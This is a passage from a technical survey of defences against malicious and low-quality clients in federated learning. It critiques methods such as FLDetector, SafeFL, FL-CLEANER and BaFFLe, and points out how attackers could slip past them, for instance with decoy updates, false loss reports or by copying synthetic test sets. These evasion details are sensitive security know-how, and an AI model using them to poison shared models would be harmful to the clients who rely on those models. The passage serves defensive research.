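| 3 | Long histories | The smaller of two clusters | Targeted attackers that flip labels |
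| 4 | Short histories | Those below the largest gap in cosine similarity to the median history | Low-quality clients |

The order matters because low-quality clients resemble attackers that add noise. The second step relies on deliberate noise pushing updates further away than poor data does. Once the attackers are gone, the low-quality clients are easier to distinguish from the rest.

The server excludes the attackers and gives low-quality clients half their normal weight. Gupta and colleagues argue that such clients may hold valuable data. For example, a cheap camera may take blurred pictures of something that no other client has photographed. Half weight also limits the harm from mistakes, since an unusual but honest client that the server misclassifies as low-quality still contributes to the model.

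In their tests, they divided MNIST and Fashion-MNIST among 40 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, which makes the data only mildly non-IID. For each low-quality client, they blurred half of its images and trained on a random 30% of its data. As the share of malicious clients rose from 12.5% to 47.5%, their method's accuracy fell by at most 0.56 percentage points on MNIST and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The geometric median lost between 9 and 13 points. The best competing method was much closer, within 1.3 points on MNIST and 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

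With 11 malicious and 3 low-quality clients, the server identified all three low-quality clients in every round, starting with the fifth on MNIST and the sixth on Fashion-MNIST. But the detection ratio that Gupta and colleagues report counts only correct detections, so it would be just as high if the server had also flagged many honest clients.

False positives are likely when a category is empty. The third step always splits the remaining clients in two and excludes the smaller group. If there are no targeted attackers, that group consists of honest clients, perhaps the children's hospitals. The fourth step also always finds a largest gap. If the remaining clients have similarities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.60, the last one is classified as low-quality, whether its images are blurred or show children. Every test included at least three label-flipping attackers and one low-quality client,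 so these cases never arose.

Other defences make no such distinction. *ASMR* (2025) describes malicious and unreliable clients separately but looks for both as "malfunctioning" clients. *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) feeds several rounds of each client's models to a neural network that labels the latest model as normal or abnormal, whatever the cause. The label applies to only that round and does not remove the client for good, because a reliable client can sometimes send a poor model too. But the network first has to train on models known to be normal, and the tests used IID data.

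### Gradient length and the shared model's record

*DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He) looks for clients whose gradients are too long. When the shared model has almost finished learning its main task, honest clients have little left to correct, so their gradients are short. An attacker adding a backdoor is still training the model on something new, so its gradients are longer. DeMAC's score, GradScore, is the length of the gradient in the network's last layer after the client's first pass through its data. The server excludes the clients with the highest scores, and it has to know how many are malicious.

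DeMAC also keeps a historical record, but of the shared model's accuracy rather than of each client. The server measures this accuracy on a validation set after every round. It starts excluding clients once the change between successive rounds has stayed below a set limit for some time, which on MNIST was 0.5 percentage points over 15 rounds. DeMAC therefore still needs a validation set, but only to decide when to start excluding clients.

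The server may start excluding clients later when their data are very different. With the default limits, DeMAC failed to stop a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and on MNIST with parameters below 0.3. It stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the attack came 200 rounds later, and on MNIST when the limit was 0.6 points instead of 0.5. In the failed tests, the server had probably not begun excluding anyone when the attack came. The score also puts unusual honest clients at risk of exclusion, because a client with a class that the model still gets wrong will have a long gradient.

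*DeMAC* includes a theorem that an attacker can't change its GradScore by scaling its update. The proof uses the gradient from before the scaling, so the server would have to trust the client to report this gradient. If the server instead calculated the score from the update it received, an attacker could halve its score by halving its update.

### Watching the loss that clients report

Bhaskar, B and V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, avoid inspecting updates altogether. In their method, FL-LTD, each client sends its average training loss $\ell_i^t$ along with its update, and the server calculates the relative change

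$$\frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A change above an upper threshold counts as a jump. A change below a lower threshold counts as a stall, but only while the loss is still high, since honest losses also level off when training is nearly complete. The server reduces a flagged client's weight for a fixed number of rounds, then restores it if nothing else looks wrong.

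The server can't check the loss that a client reports. If the thresholds are 1% and 50%, an attacker can report losses of 1.00, 0.90, 0.81 and so on, each 10% below the last, and send any update it likes. An honest client with many wrong labels may be worse off, because its true loss can stall at a high level.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested FL-LTD on non-IID MNIST data with five clients over 20 rounds. One client altered the losses it reported. They report a final accuracy of 0.84 for FL-LTD and 0.41 for plain averaging. However, plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses, so altering them can't have lowered its accuracy. Either the malicious client also sent harmful updates, or the two runs differed in some other way that the paper doesn't describe. The result therefore doesn't show how well FL-LTD works against false loss reports, and it doesn't cover an attacker that reports plausible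 losses.

### Clients that the server seldom sees

A record is useful only if a client takes part often enough. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how often this requirement fails. If a client joins each of $T$ rounds with probability $s$, and the detector needs at least $r$ updates from it, then

$$\Pr(\text{fewer than } r \text{ updates}) \ge 1 - \frac{sT}{r}$$

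If a server samples 1,000 of ten million phones per round, each phone takes part once on average over 10,000 rounds, so at least 90% of phones will send fewer than 10 updates. Even with 100 clients and 10 sampled per round, a given client has a 98% chance of sending fewer than 10 updates in 50 rounds.

Subtler attacks take more updates to detect. To detect 80% of attackers with a false positive rate of 5%, a standard statistical test needs about $7.85\,(\sigma/\|b\|)^2$ updates, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\|b\|$ is the length of the attacker's bias. This is 8 updates if the noise and bias are equal, and 71 if the noise is three times the bias.

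Long absences are a further problem for FLDetector, which predicts each update from the one in the previous round. If a client has been away for 40 rounds, the server has to predict across a much larger change in the model, where its curvature estimate is less reliable. Tracking client histories is therefore better suited to a few dozen hospitals than to phones. An attacker who can register new accounts can also abandon one that has a bad record.

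Behfar and Mortier propose training several models in parallel on different random groups of clients and looking for models that diverge. This requires less data about each client, but honest clients with different data also make the models diverge. Their method uses a validation set to compute part of its score.

### Honest data that change

If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, its updates may change abruptly. FLDetector can tolerate one such change. Suppose honest clients normally have a prediction error of 1, and the new machine raises the hospital's error to 10 for a single round. The hospital's average error over 10 rounds is then 1.9, well below that of an attacker with an error of 5 in every round. The next prediction starts from the hospital's new update, so the error soon returns to normal. But a phone whose owner takes very different photographs every week would keep a high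 average error.

Gupta and colleagues' long history adapts more slowly because it gives old updates the same weight as new ones. After 100 rounds with the old machine, it takes another 100 rounds before the new one accounts for half of the updates in the sum.

Changes can also affect all clients at once, for example when winter comes. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) presents a defence that compares clients with a baseline of previously accepted updates, which can be fixed or move during training. If all the clients sampled in a round are far from the baseline, the server suspends the decisions that depend on this distance. This helps with a shared change, but not when only one hospital changes.

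### Attackers that are consistent from the start

FLDetector assumes that attackers make up their updates instead of computing them by the normal training procedure. A client that flips its labels violates this assumption because it trains normally on the wrong labels. Its gradients therefore follow the same exact rule as an honest client's, with the curvature of its own loss. The result by Farhadkhani and colleagues suggests that many other attacks could take this form, since an attacker can often get the same effect by training correctly on made-up data.

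Attackers can even be steadier than honest clients, whose updates vary with the random batches they train on. When Zhang and colleagues left out the curvature term in one MNIST test with Krum and the A Little Is Enough attack, the server flagged 97% of honest clients and none of the malicious ones. The complete method made no errors in this test, but when *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) retested it against the same attack on three datasets, the method flagged every honest client and no attackers.

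Gupta and colleagues' method can catch consistent attackers because it compares the clients' long histories with one another. But it has the same weakness as single-round comparisons, since a small group of honest clients with unusual data can also have a distinctive long history.

### Attackers that behave well at first

A server may be able to detect when a previously honest client starts attacking. In one FLDetector test, the malicious clients alternated between attacking for 50 rounds and behaving honestly for 50. Their scores rose quickly at the start of each attack, and the server could identify them about 10 rounds after the first attack began. Their scores returned to normal when the attack stopped, so a server that had missed them would have had little basis for flagging them later.

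Zhang and colleagues also tried an attacker that knows about FLDetector and keeps its updates close to the server's predictions. This lowered detection accuracy, but the backdoor rarely worked because the attacker had to weaken its updates. They tested this only with the backdoor attack that scales up updates and with the median as the combining rule.

Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, consider attackers that poison their data only in every third round. The server compares each client's update with a moving average of that client's past updates and flags the smaller group of clients, whose updates agree less with their own past. This method is suited to detecting attackers that keep switching between clean and poisoned data. If an attacker switches once and then keeps poisoning, the moving average gradually comes to reflect the poisoned updates. For example, if the average keeps 90% of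 its old value each round, more than half of it comes from poisoned updates after seven rounds of the attack.

Gupta and colleagues assume that attackers attack in every round, and they leave clients that switch between honest and malicious roles to future work. Their server confirms a client as malicious only after flagging it in two consecutive rounds. If a client with otherwise steady updates reversed every second update, its three-round average would alternate between the honest and the reversed direction. The first step would then never flag it twice in a row, although its updates would also largely cancel out.

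### Tracing an attack after it has worked

A stored history can also help after someone discovers a backdoor. *FLForensics*, the method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, starts from one input $x$ that the attack has caused the model to misclassify as $y$. The server saves the shared model and the clients' updates every 10 rounds. It then adds up how much each client's saved updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

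$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\,\nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top u_i^t$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for giving $x$ the label $y$, $u_i^t$ is the client's update, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The sum covers the saved rounds in which the client took part.

Some honest clients also get high scores. If the backdoor makes the model read stamped images as zeros, a client with many real zeros will also have pushed the model towards "zero". The server therefore calculates a second score for an unrelated input, such as random noise. The honest client pushes the model towards "zero" on both inputs, while the attacker does so mainly on the stamped one.

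On CIFAR-10 with $q = 0.5$ and 20% of clients malicious, FLForensics made no errors under two of three backdoor attacks, even though the malicious clients attacked in every round. Using only the first score, it wrongly flagged more than a tenth of honest clients. When the clients' data differed more, at $q = 0.7$, it missed 15% of malicious clients but still flagged no honest ones. The saved models and updates took up about 15 gigabytes for 100 clients.

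This approach doesn't need a representative dataset, and it can catch attackers that have behaved consistently from the start. But someone first has to notice a misclassified input and recognize it as the result of an attack, by which time the model may already be in use.

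## Testing client models on inputs the server generates

FLForensics starts from an input that a backdoor has already made the model misclassify. A server can instead generate its own inputs and run every client's model on them before it combines the updates. The test needs only the model a client has just sent, so it also works for clients the server has never seen before.

These inputs don't have to resemble the clients' data. All clients in a round start from the same shared model, and a few steps of honest training don't move them far from it. Honest models should therefore respond in similar ways to almost any input, even an image made of random dots, whereas a tampered model may respond quite differently. Dou and colleagues therefore require only that honest and malicious models perform differently on their synthetic dataset, which is a much weaker requirement than Cao and colleagues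 place on a root dataset. But an honest client with unusual data also moves its model in an unusual direction, so these tests, like earlier ones, can wrongly flag it.

### Synthetic examples from earlier shared models

SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, has three stages:

1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the client models into clusters with K-means, which works like 2-means clustering but can form more than two clusters. It averages only the models in the largest cluster and records the resulting shared model.
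2. It uses the recorded models to generate 100 synthetic examples. It does this only once.
3. In later rounds, it computes the loss of each client's model on these examples and rejects models whose losses stand out.

The second stage relies on dataset condensation, a technique for making a small dataset that trains a network in much the same way as a large one. Let $w_s$ be the recorded model at round $s$, and let $\Delta$ be a number of training steps (15 in all the tests). The server looks for images $X$ and labels $Y$ that solve

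$$\min_{X,\,Y}\; \big\|\hat w - w_{s+\Delta}\big\|^2$$

where $\hat w$ is the model that results from starting at $w_s$ and training on the synthetic examples for $\Delta$ steps. In each iteration the server picks a random $s$, trains for 15 steps and measures the distance to $w_{s+15}$. It then adjusts every pixel and every label slightly, in the direction that shortens this distance. Dou and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

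A model with a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates the procedure. Suppose a hospital whose data favour the value $v$ has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - v)^2$, and each round is one training step that moves $\theta$ halfway to $v$. If every hospital's data favour 4, the shared model goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3. A synthetic example that favours $x$ would take the model from 0 to $0.5x$ and then to $0.75x$. The model reaches 3 after two steps only if $x$ is 4, so the server has recovered the value that the hospitals' data favour without seeing the data.

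SafeFL has two versions of the final test. One rejects every model whose loss is above the median and weights the others in inverse proportion to their losses. The other groups the losses with mean-shift, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions without needing the number of clusters in advance, and keeps the models in the largest cluster.

The results for the median version don't fit its description. It should always reject about half the clients, so its detection accuracy would be about 0.50 when all clients are honest and at most 0.80 when 30% are malicious. Dou and colleagues report 0.94 on CIFAR-10 without an attack, and between 0.87 and 1.00 in their main tests with 30% malicious clients. They must have used a different rule or counted its results differently.

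The clustering version had an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00 on five image datasets under six kinds of attack, again with 30% of clients malicious. One of the five, Tiny-ImageNet, has twice as many classes as there were synthetic examples, which supports the idea that the examples needn't represent the clients' data. Their number still matters, however. Against a mixture of an untargeted attack and a backdoor on CIFAR-10, going from 10 examples to 150 raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.98. The method also worked when clients took part only occasionally, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 when the server sampled 20% of clients per round.

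### How skew and poisoning enter the examples

The synthetic examples can reflect only what the recorded models have learned, and the first clustering step determines which clients those models learn from. SafeFL assumes that the largest cluster is honest, which may be false even when most clients are honest. In the default CIFAR-10 test, 70 honest clients were spread over ten main classes, about seven per class. If the clustering had separated honest clients by class, 30 malicious clients with similar models would have formed the largest cluster.

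The server can also lose unusual clients when it keeps only honest ones. Suppose that six hospitals treat adults and have data that favour 4, two children's hospitals have data that favour 10, and two clients are malicious. The server keeps the six similar models, records 0, 2 and 3 as before, and again generates an example that favours 4. Nothing in this example reflects the children's hospitals. Once the shared model has settled at 4, the clients have these losses:

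| Client | Value it sends | Loss on the synthetic example |
|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital | 4 | 0.0 |
| Malicious client | 6 | 2.0 |
| Children's hospital | 7 | 4.5 |

Both versions of SafeFL would reject the children's hospitals, which look worse than the malicious clients. Keeping all eight honest hospitals in the first stage would help, but a children's hospital would still have nine times the loss of an adult hospital, because the shared model and the synthetic example would both settle at 5.5.

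Skewed data did little harm in the tests. On CIFAR-10, the clustering version's accuracy stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 as $q$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and between 0.92 and 0.99 when each client had only three classes. But no client in these tests was as isolated as a children's hospital. With 70 honest clients holding three classes each, an average class was held by 21 of them. Dou and colleagues report only overall accuracy for these tests, so it isn't clear whether the errors fell mainly on specialists.

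Dou and colleagues checked whether SafeFL makes the shared model unfair by comparing its predictions for CIFAR-10's odd-numbered and even-numbered classes. Without an attack, SafeFL added no bias beyond that of plain averaging. This test could easily miss the loss of one rare class, because each group combines five classes. The test is also milder than its description suggests, because one of the two settings they call highly non-IID has $q = 0.1$, which is IID for ten classes by their own definition.

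The choice of clustering algorithm affected detection accuracy more than the skew did. With K-means for the models and mean-shift for the losses, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was at least 0.95 under all six attacks. With mean-shift for both, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. With K-means followed by DBSCAN, another algorithm that looks for dense regions, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, where 0.70 is the score for flagging nobody. An operator who doesn't know which clients are malicious would have trouble telling which combination works.

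A malicious client that gets into the largest cluster in the early rounds can poison the test as well as the model. The server optimizes the labels along with the images, so if the recorded models misclassify some sevens as ones, the synthetic examples may contain the same error. The attackers in the experiments were active from the first round, and the clustering version still had an accuracy of at least 0.91 with 40% of clients malicious. Dou and colleagues didn't test larger shares, which they consider impractical for an attacker.

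Attackers may also be able to approximate the synthetic examples. Any client that takes part in the early rounds receives the same shared models that the server records, so it could generate similar examples and then adjust its harmful model until the loss on them is low. Dou and colleagues tested an attacker that knew the defence and every client's model, and accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. But they used a general recipe for adaptive attacks from 2021 and don't mention trying to reproduce the synthetic examples.

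Another method, FedREDefense, applies condensation to each client separately. According to Dou and colleagues, the server tries to reconstruct a client's model from condensed data and flags the client if the reconstruction error is too large. Like FLDetector, this method is suited to catching attackers who invent their updates, because there may be no small dataset that produces such a model. It would probably miss clients that flip their labels and then train normally.

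### Comparing activations instead of losses

Random noise has no labels, so the server can't use it to compute a loss. *FedNIA* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif, 2025) instead uses activations, the outputs of the neurons inside the network. In each round, the server generates 100 inputs of random noise, runs every client's model on them and averages each neuron's activation over the inputs. It does the same for the shared model that the clients started from.

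The server then trains an autoencoder on the shared model's averages. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike those it trained on. The score of client $i$ is the error $e_i$ that the autoencoder makes in reconstructing that client's averages. The server rejects the client if

$$e_i > \bar e + \lambda\sigma$$

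where $\bar e$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the clients' errors and $\lambda$ is a constant. (The published formula for the last step keeps the clients with high errors, which must be a slip.)

Large groups of attackers can defeat this threshold because their own errors raise the mean and the standard deviation. If a share $m$ of clients all have the same high error and the rest have an error of zero, the server catches the attackers only if $\lambda < \sqrt{(1-m)/m}$. With $\lambda = 2$, it would catch none of them if they made up a fifth or more of the clients, however large their errors.

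Random noise contains no skew or poisoning, but the standard of comparison can contain both because it comes from the current shared model. If an attack gets through in one round, clients in the next round are compared with a poisoned model. An honest client that has learned something new is also at a disadvantage, because its activations will differ from those of a shared model that hasn't learned it yet.

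Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients, of which 2% to 20% were malicious. The attackers altered images, flipped labels or planted a backdoor, and they didn't know how the server combined the updates. FedNIA outperformed every method it was compared with under all three types of attack. Without an attack, it learned more slowly than plain averaging at first but eventually reached about the same accuracy. Hallaji and colleagues describe the clients' data as non-IID, but they gave each client an equally large random sample of a shuffled dataset. The clients' class mixes would have differed only by chance, so these tests are little help in judging how FedNIA handles clients with unusual data.

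FedCAM also scores clients by their activations, but it uses real images as inputs. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) reports that FedCAM works very well against untargeted attacks when data are IID. When data aren't IID, the clients with the most unusual data get errors similar to the attackers', and the server loses about half of the clients in each round because it rejects every client whose error is above the mean.

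FL-CLEANER is an extension of FedCAM that tries to fix both problems. It isn't free of server-held data, since the server needs 250 labelled images, or 500 to stop backdoors. Ben Ghali and colleagues drew these at random from the test set. (They call them a trigger set, but the images have nothing to do with backdoor triggers.)

Before federated training begins, the server trains its own copy of the initial model on these images. It ignores the first ten passes, when activations are still erratic, and records activations from the next ten to give the autoencoder more training data than a single pass would. The server subtracts the geometric median of the recorded activations, then trains the autoencoder on the results, with each image's class as an additional input. During federated training, it subtracts the geometric median of the clients' activations before measuring each client's reconstruction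 error. This step requires an honest majority, which Ben Ghali and colleagues assume.

The server sorts the clients by error instead of cutting at the mean. It accepts them in order, starting with the lowest error, until the gap to the next client is larger than 30% of the distance between the lowest and highest errors. Suppose the honest clients' errors range from 0.01 to 0.02, and a malicious client has an error of 0.08. The largest permitted gap is 30% of 0.07, or 0.021, so the server stops before the malicious client, whose error is 0.06 above the highest honest error.

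As with the two-means clustering of losses, an attacker can get around this rule with a decoy. If a second malicious client sends a model with an error of 0.25, the permitted gap grows to 0.072 and the server accepts the first malicious client's model. The rule can also reject an honest client whose error is higher than the others'. If all clients are honest and their errors lie between 0.01 and 0.02 except for one at 0.03, the permitted gap is 0.006 and the server rejects the client at 0.03.

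Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 50 of which took part in each round. They divided the data in two ways. The first was a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 1. The second gave each client only two classes, with several hundred images for some clients and about 40 for others. When 30% of all clients were malicious, FL-CLEANER caught every one of them under four untargeted attacks and flagged no honest clients. Without an attack, it flagged fewer than 1% of clients.

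This is a strong result for clients with two classes each, but every client was a specialist, so none was the only one. The attacks were also crude. In one, the malicious clients set every weight to 0.01, which makes a network give all classes the same score. In the others, they reversed the signs of their updates, multiplied the updates by ten or added random noise. Ben Ghali and colleagues didn't test label flipping, which produces a working model that makes systematic errors.

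The server's images can be skewed even though they don't come from the clients. In these tests, the images came from the same benchmark as the clients' data. Ben Ghali and colleagues don't report how the size or content of the image set affects the results.

### Test images from the clients or from an outside generator

In FedGuard, described by Ben Ghali and colleagues, each client trains a conditional autoencoder on its own data, in addition to the usual model, and sends the server the decoder, which turns a class label into an image. The server uses all the decoders to generate a labelled test set, then keeps only the client models that reach a certain accuracy on it. The test set therefore draws on every client's data, including the children's hospital's.

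Malicious clients also contribute to the test set. Suppose 30 of 100 clients send generators that produce an image of a one when given the label "seven", and make similar substitutions for every other class. If each generator supplies the same number of images, a perfect model will match only 70% of the labels, while a model trained on the attackers' substitutions will match 30%. The server can still tell the two apart, but if most clients are malicious, the harmful model will score higher.

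FedGuard can also fail when every client is honest. Suppose ten clients each hold data from a different class, and after local training each client's model assigns almost every input to that client's class. Each model would then have an accuracy of about 10% on a test set that covers all ten classes. A threshold high enough to exclude harmful models would exclude all ten.

Ben Ghali and colleagues count FedGuard among the defences that withstand untargeted attacks when data are IID. They doubt that it suits non-IID data, where some clients have too few examples to train a generator. Training a generator also adds a lot of computation for each client. A generator can also leak private information, such as whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data.

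A server can avoid these problems by generating images without the clients' help. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, presents a method that uses synthetic versions of CIFAR-10 and of a dataset called Birds as calibration data to establish what normal behavior looks like. The server gives each client a nonconformity score, which measures how far the client departs from normal, and flags clients whose scores exceed a threshold that adapts to the scores.

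Alharbi bases the score on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. If a model gives class $c$ a probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

With ten classes, $H$ is 2.30 if all of them are equally likely. It is 0.54 if one class has a probability of 0.9 and the other nine share the rest equally. Entropy can be computed without labels, but it doesn't depend on which class has the highest probability. For an image of a cat, $H$ is 0.54 whether the model assigns the 0.9 to "cat" or to "dog". A score based only on entropy could therefore miss a client that has flipped its labels consistently and learned them well.

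Alharbi tested the method against three backdoor attacks and two attacks that manipulate gradients, including A Little Is Enough. The data were non-IID, with Dirichlet parameters of 0.9 and 0.5, and in some tests 40% of clients were malicious. In the thesis, Alharbi reports that the method consistently outperformed existing defences. Because the server generates the calibration images without client data, malicious clients can't poison them. But the server has to know which classes the clients have, and synthetic X-rays of adults would be as poor as real ones for testing a model from a children's hospital.

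### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

The server doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so its test images don't contain it. If a backdoored model and an honest one gave identical outputs on every image without the trigger, the server couldn't tell them apart by measuring loss, accuracy or entropy on those images. FedGuard is clearly vulnerable to this, since it judges models only by their accuracy and an attacker can train its own generator on clean images.

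Most of the backdoor attacks in these tests had side effects that a server could detect without the trigger. In two of the attacks on SafeFL, the malicious clients also scaled up their models, which can distort the outputs for almost any input, so detecting these clients doesn't prove that the server could detect the backdoor itself. In the tests of FedNIA, according to the formula for the attack, a malicious client adds the trigger to its images of the digit 1 and relabels them. If the client kept no clean copies, it had no correctly labelled images of a 1 left to train on, and its model would have lost the ability to recognize ordinary 1s.

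Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER against two backdoor attacks. In the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on a different part of the trigger. In Neurotoxin, the attacker changes only parameters that other clients' updates are unlikely to overwrite. The table gives the share of stamped images on which the backdoor worked, followed by the model's accuracy on ordinary images:

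| Dataset and attack | No defence | FL-CLEANER |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, distributed | 95.4% / 21.2% | 0.2% / 95.0% |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 9.1% / 92.8% | 0.0% / 95.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed | 6.1% / 65.8% | 0.2% / 67.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 100% / 59.6% | 0.3% / 69.1% |

Two of the four attacks barely worked even without a defence. The distributed attack on MNIST worked, but it ruined the model for ordinary images, so the server could have noticed it without any special method. Neurotoxin on Fashion-MNIST is the most informative case, though it too reduced accuracy on ordinary images by almost ten percentage points compared with FL-CLEANER. All four tests used the Dirichlet split because the attackers had trouble planting a backdoor when each client had only two classes.

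SafeFL's results against subtler attacks are harder to explain. Its clustering version had an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00 against Neurotoxin and two other advanced backdoors on five datasets. One of the three attacks was clean-label, meaning that the attacker leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct. Dou and colleagues don't explain why a model with such a backdoor should have a high loss on synthetic examples that contain no trigger, so it is hard to predict whether SafeFL would detect other backdoors of this kind.

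BackdoorIndicator, one of the methods Dou and colleagues compare with SafeFL, addresses the missing trigger more directly. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it on an extra task using images unlike the clients' data. When the models come back, the server checks how well each one still performs this task. Honest training should largely erase this ability, while training a backdoor tends to preserve it, so the server rejects models that still perform the task too well. On CIFAR-10, this detected the distributed backdoor attack without error. It was much weaker against Neurotoxin. If the two error columns are swapped here as well, it missed 39% of malicious clients and flagged 18% of honest ones.

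## Evidence supplied by the clients themselves or by an outside auditor

A server's synthetic X-rays may not resemble those of children, but a children's hospital has many real X-rays of children and can test a model on them without sharing any images. FedGuard has clients send the server image generators for testing models. More simply, the server can send the model to some clients and ask them how well it works.

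### Letting clients vote on the shared model

Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, have clients vote on each new shared model before the server adopts it:

1. The server combines the updates as usual. It sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with about 20 of the most recently accepted models.
2. Each of these evaluators runs all the models on its own data and counts the errors for each class.
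3. An evaluator votes to reject the new model if the latest change in its errors looks unlike the earlier changes.
4. If at least $q$ evaluators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

For each class $y$, the evaluator calculates the share of its examples that belong to $y$ but that the model misclassifies, and the share that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. With ten classes, the change from one model to the next is a list of 20 numbers. The evaluator scores the newest list by its local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. It votes to reject the new model if this score is above the average for the last few accepted models. Ordinary changes will often score above that average, so a single evaluator probably raises many false alarms, and the server relies on the vote to filter them out.

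Andreina and colleagues tested the vote on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. A single malicious client replaced the shared model with one that classified cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No evaluator had such pictures, so the evaluators could detect the backdoor only through its side effects on other images. With $q = 5$, the clients caught every attack and rejected 2% to 3% of clean models. A server that tested the models alone, on 1% to 10% of the data, also caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of clean models. The server's data came from the same source as the clients', so the clients probably rejected fewer clean models more because they had ten votes than because they had better test data.

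The clients' data did help against an attacker that knew the rule. Such an attacker can adjust its update until it causes no suspicious change in errors on the attacker's own images, but it can't test the update on other clients' images. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three settings. The clients alone missed a ninth in one setting, and clients and server voting together missed none.

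Detection depends heavily on the number of earlier models sent to the evaluators. With 10 instead of 20, the evaluators missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, they missed 20% to 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. An operator without known attacks to test against would have trouble choosing this number. Sending 20 models of 10 megabytes each adds about 200 megabytes per evaluator in each round, though Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 20 megabytes.

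BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because evaluators see only combined models. For the same reason, it can't tell the server which client to exclude, so the server has to discard the whole round even if only one update is malicious. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) object in *FLShield* that attackers could use this to block training. If 10% of clients are malicious and ten clients train in each round, 65% of rounds include at least one of them.

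### When only two of ten evaluators can see the harm

Suppose ten hospitals evaluate a model that has stopped recognizing a childhood disease. Two are children's hospitals and see the errors. The other eight have no patients with the disease, so the model looks fine to them. The server receives two votes to reject and eight to accept.

The server would receive the same votes if the model were clean and two malicious evaluators wanted to stall training. With $q = 5$, the server accepts the model in both cases, and the attack on the childhood disease succeeds. With $q = 2$, it rejects the model, as the children's hospitals voted, but any two malicious evaluators can then block every clean model. If 10% of a large population of clients are malicious, a random panel of ten includes at least two of them in 26% of rounds.

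More generally, let $m$ of $n$ evaluators be liars, and let $e$ be the share of honest evaluators that overlook a harmful model. The server can reject this model only if $q \le (1-e)(n-m)$, and it can stop the liars from blocking clean models only if $q > m$. Some value of $q$ can satisfy both conditions only if

$$m < \frac{(1-e)\,n}{2-e}$$

In the tests of attackers who knew the rule, up to half of the ten evaluators overlooked a harmful model. The server can tolerate three liars when $e = 0.5$, but only one when $e = 0.8$, as in the hospital example. These figures assume that honest evaluators never reject a clean model. If half of them did, no value of $q$ would work, even without liars.

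With client voting, the server therefore doesn't need a representative dataset, but the panel of evaluators has to be representative. A panel drawn at random may not include enough clients with examples of a rare class. If a fifth of all clients have the disease in their data, a panel of ten includes five or more of them only 3% of the time. BaFFLe's tests were easier in this respect because they used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, which gives most clients examples of many classes.

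### Reporting losses class by class

FLShield, the method of Kabir and colleagues, replaces the single vote with a separate report for each class. An evaluator reports how much a candidate model lowers the average loss on each class compared with the previous shared model. It leaves a class blank if it has too few examples. The server then

1. estimates the blank entries from the others,
2. drops reports that look like outliers,
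3. averages the remaining reports for each class and takes the worst class as the model's score, and
4. keeps the clients behind the best-scoring half of the candidate models.

In the hospital example, the eight general hospitals would leave the entry for the childhood disease blank instead of voting to accept, so the two children's hospitals would determine that entry. One bad class is enough to give a model a low score. But if two malicious evaluators also claim to have patients with the disease, the server has two honest reports and two false ones. FLShield therefore needs an honest majority among the evaluators that report on each class, much as BoBa needs one in each of its clusters.

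Kabir and colleagues tested both versions of FLShield with 40% of clients malicious. When these clients labelled CIFAR-10's cars as trucks, the undefended model recognized 51% of cars. Models trained with the two versions of FLShield recognized 81% and 84%, and a model trained without malicious updates recognized 84%.

In a non-IID test on Fashion-MNIST, half of each client's examples came from its main class. Evaluators sent nearly the same reports whether their main classes differed (average distance 0.0128) or matched (0.0126). But each client had 600 examples, including about 33 from each of the other nine classes, so every evaluator could report on every class. Kabir and colleagues also deleted entries at random and found that even filling the gaps with an average usually worked, but random gaps are much easier to fill than those left when eight of ten evaluators lack a class.

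The server always discards half of the candidates, even when all clients are honest. Kabir and colleagues consider this an advantage because it removes updates that don't generalize well. Those could include an update from a children's hospital, if it raises the loss on a disease that only adults get.

### False reports and leaked models

Malicious evaluators can do serious harm if the server relies on their reports. In one test of FLShield, they altered their true reports just enough to get harmful models accepted. The server caught only 10% of malicious updates and rejected 73% of honest ones without the outlier filter, but caught all the malicious updates with it.

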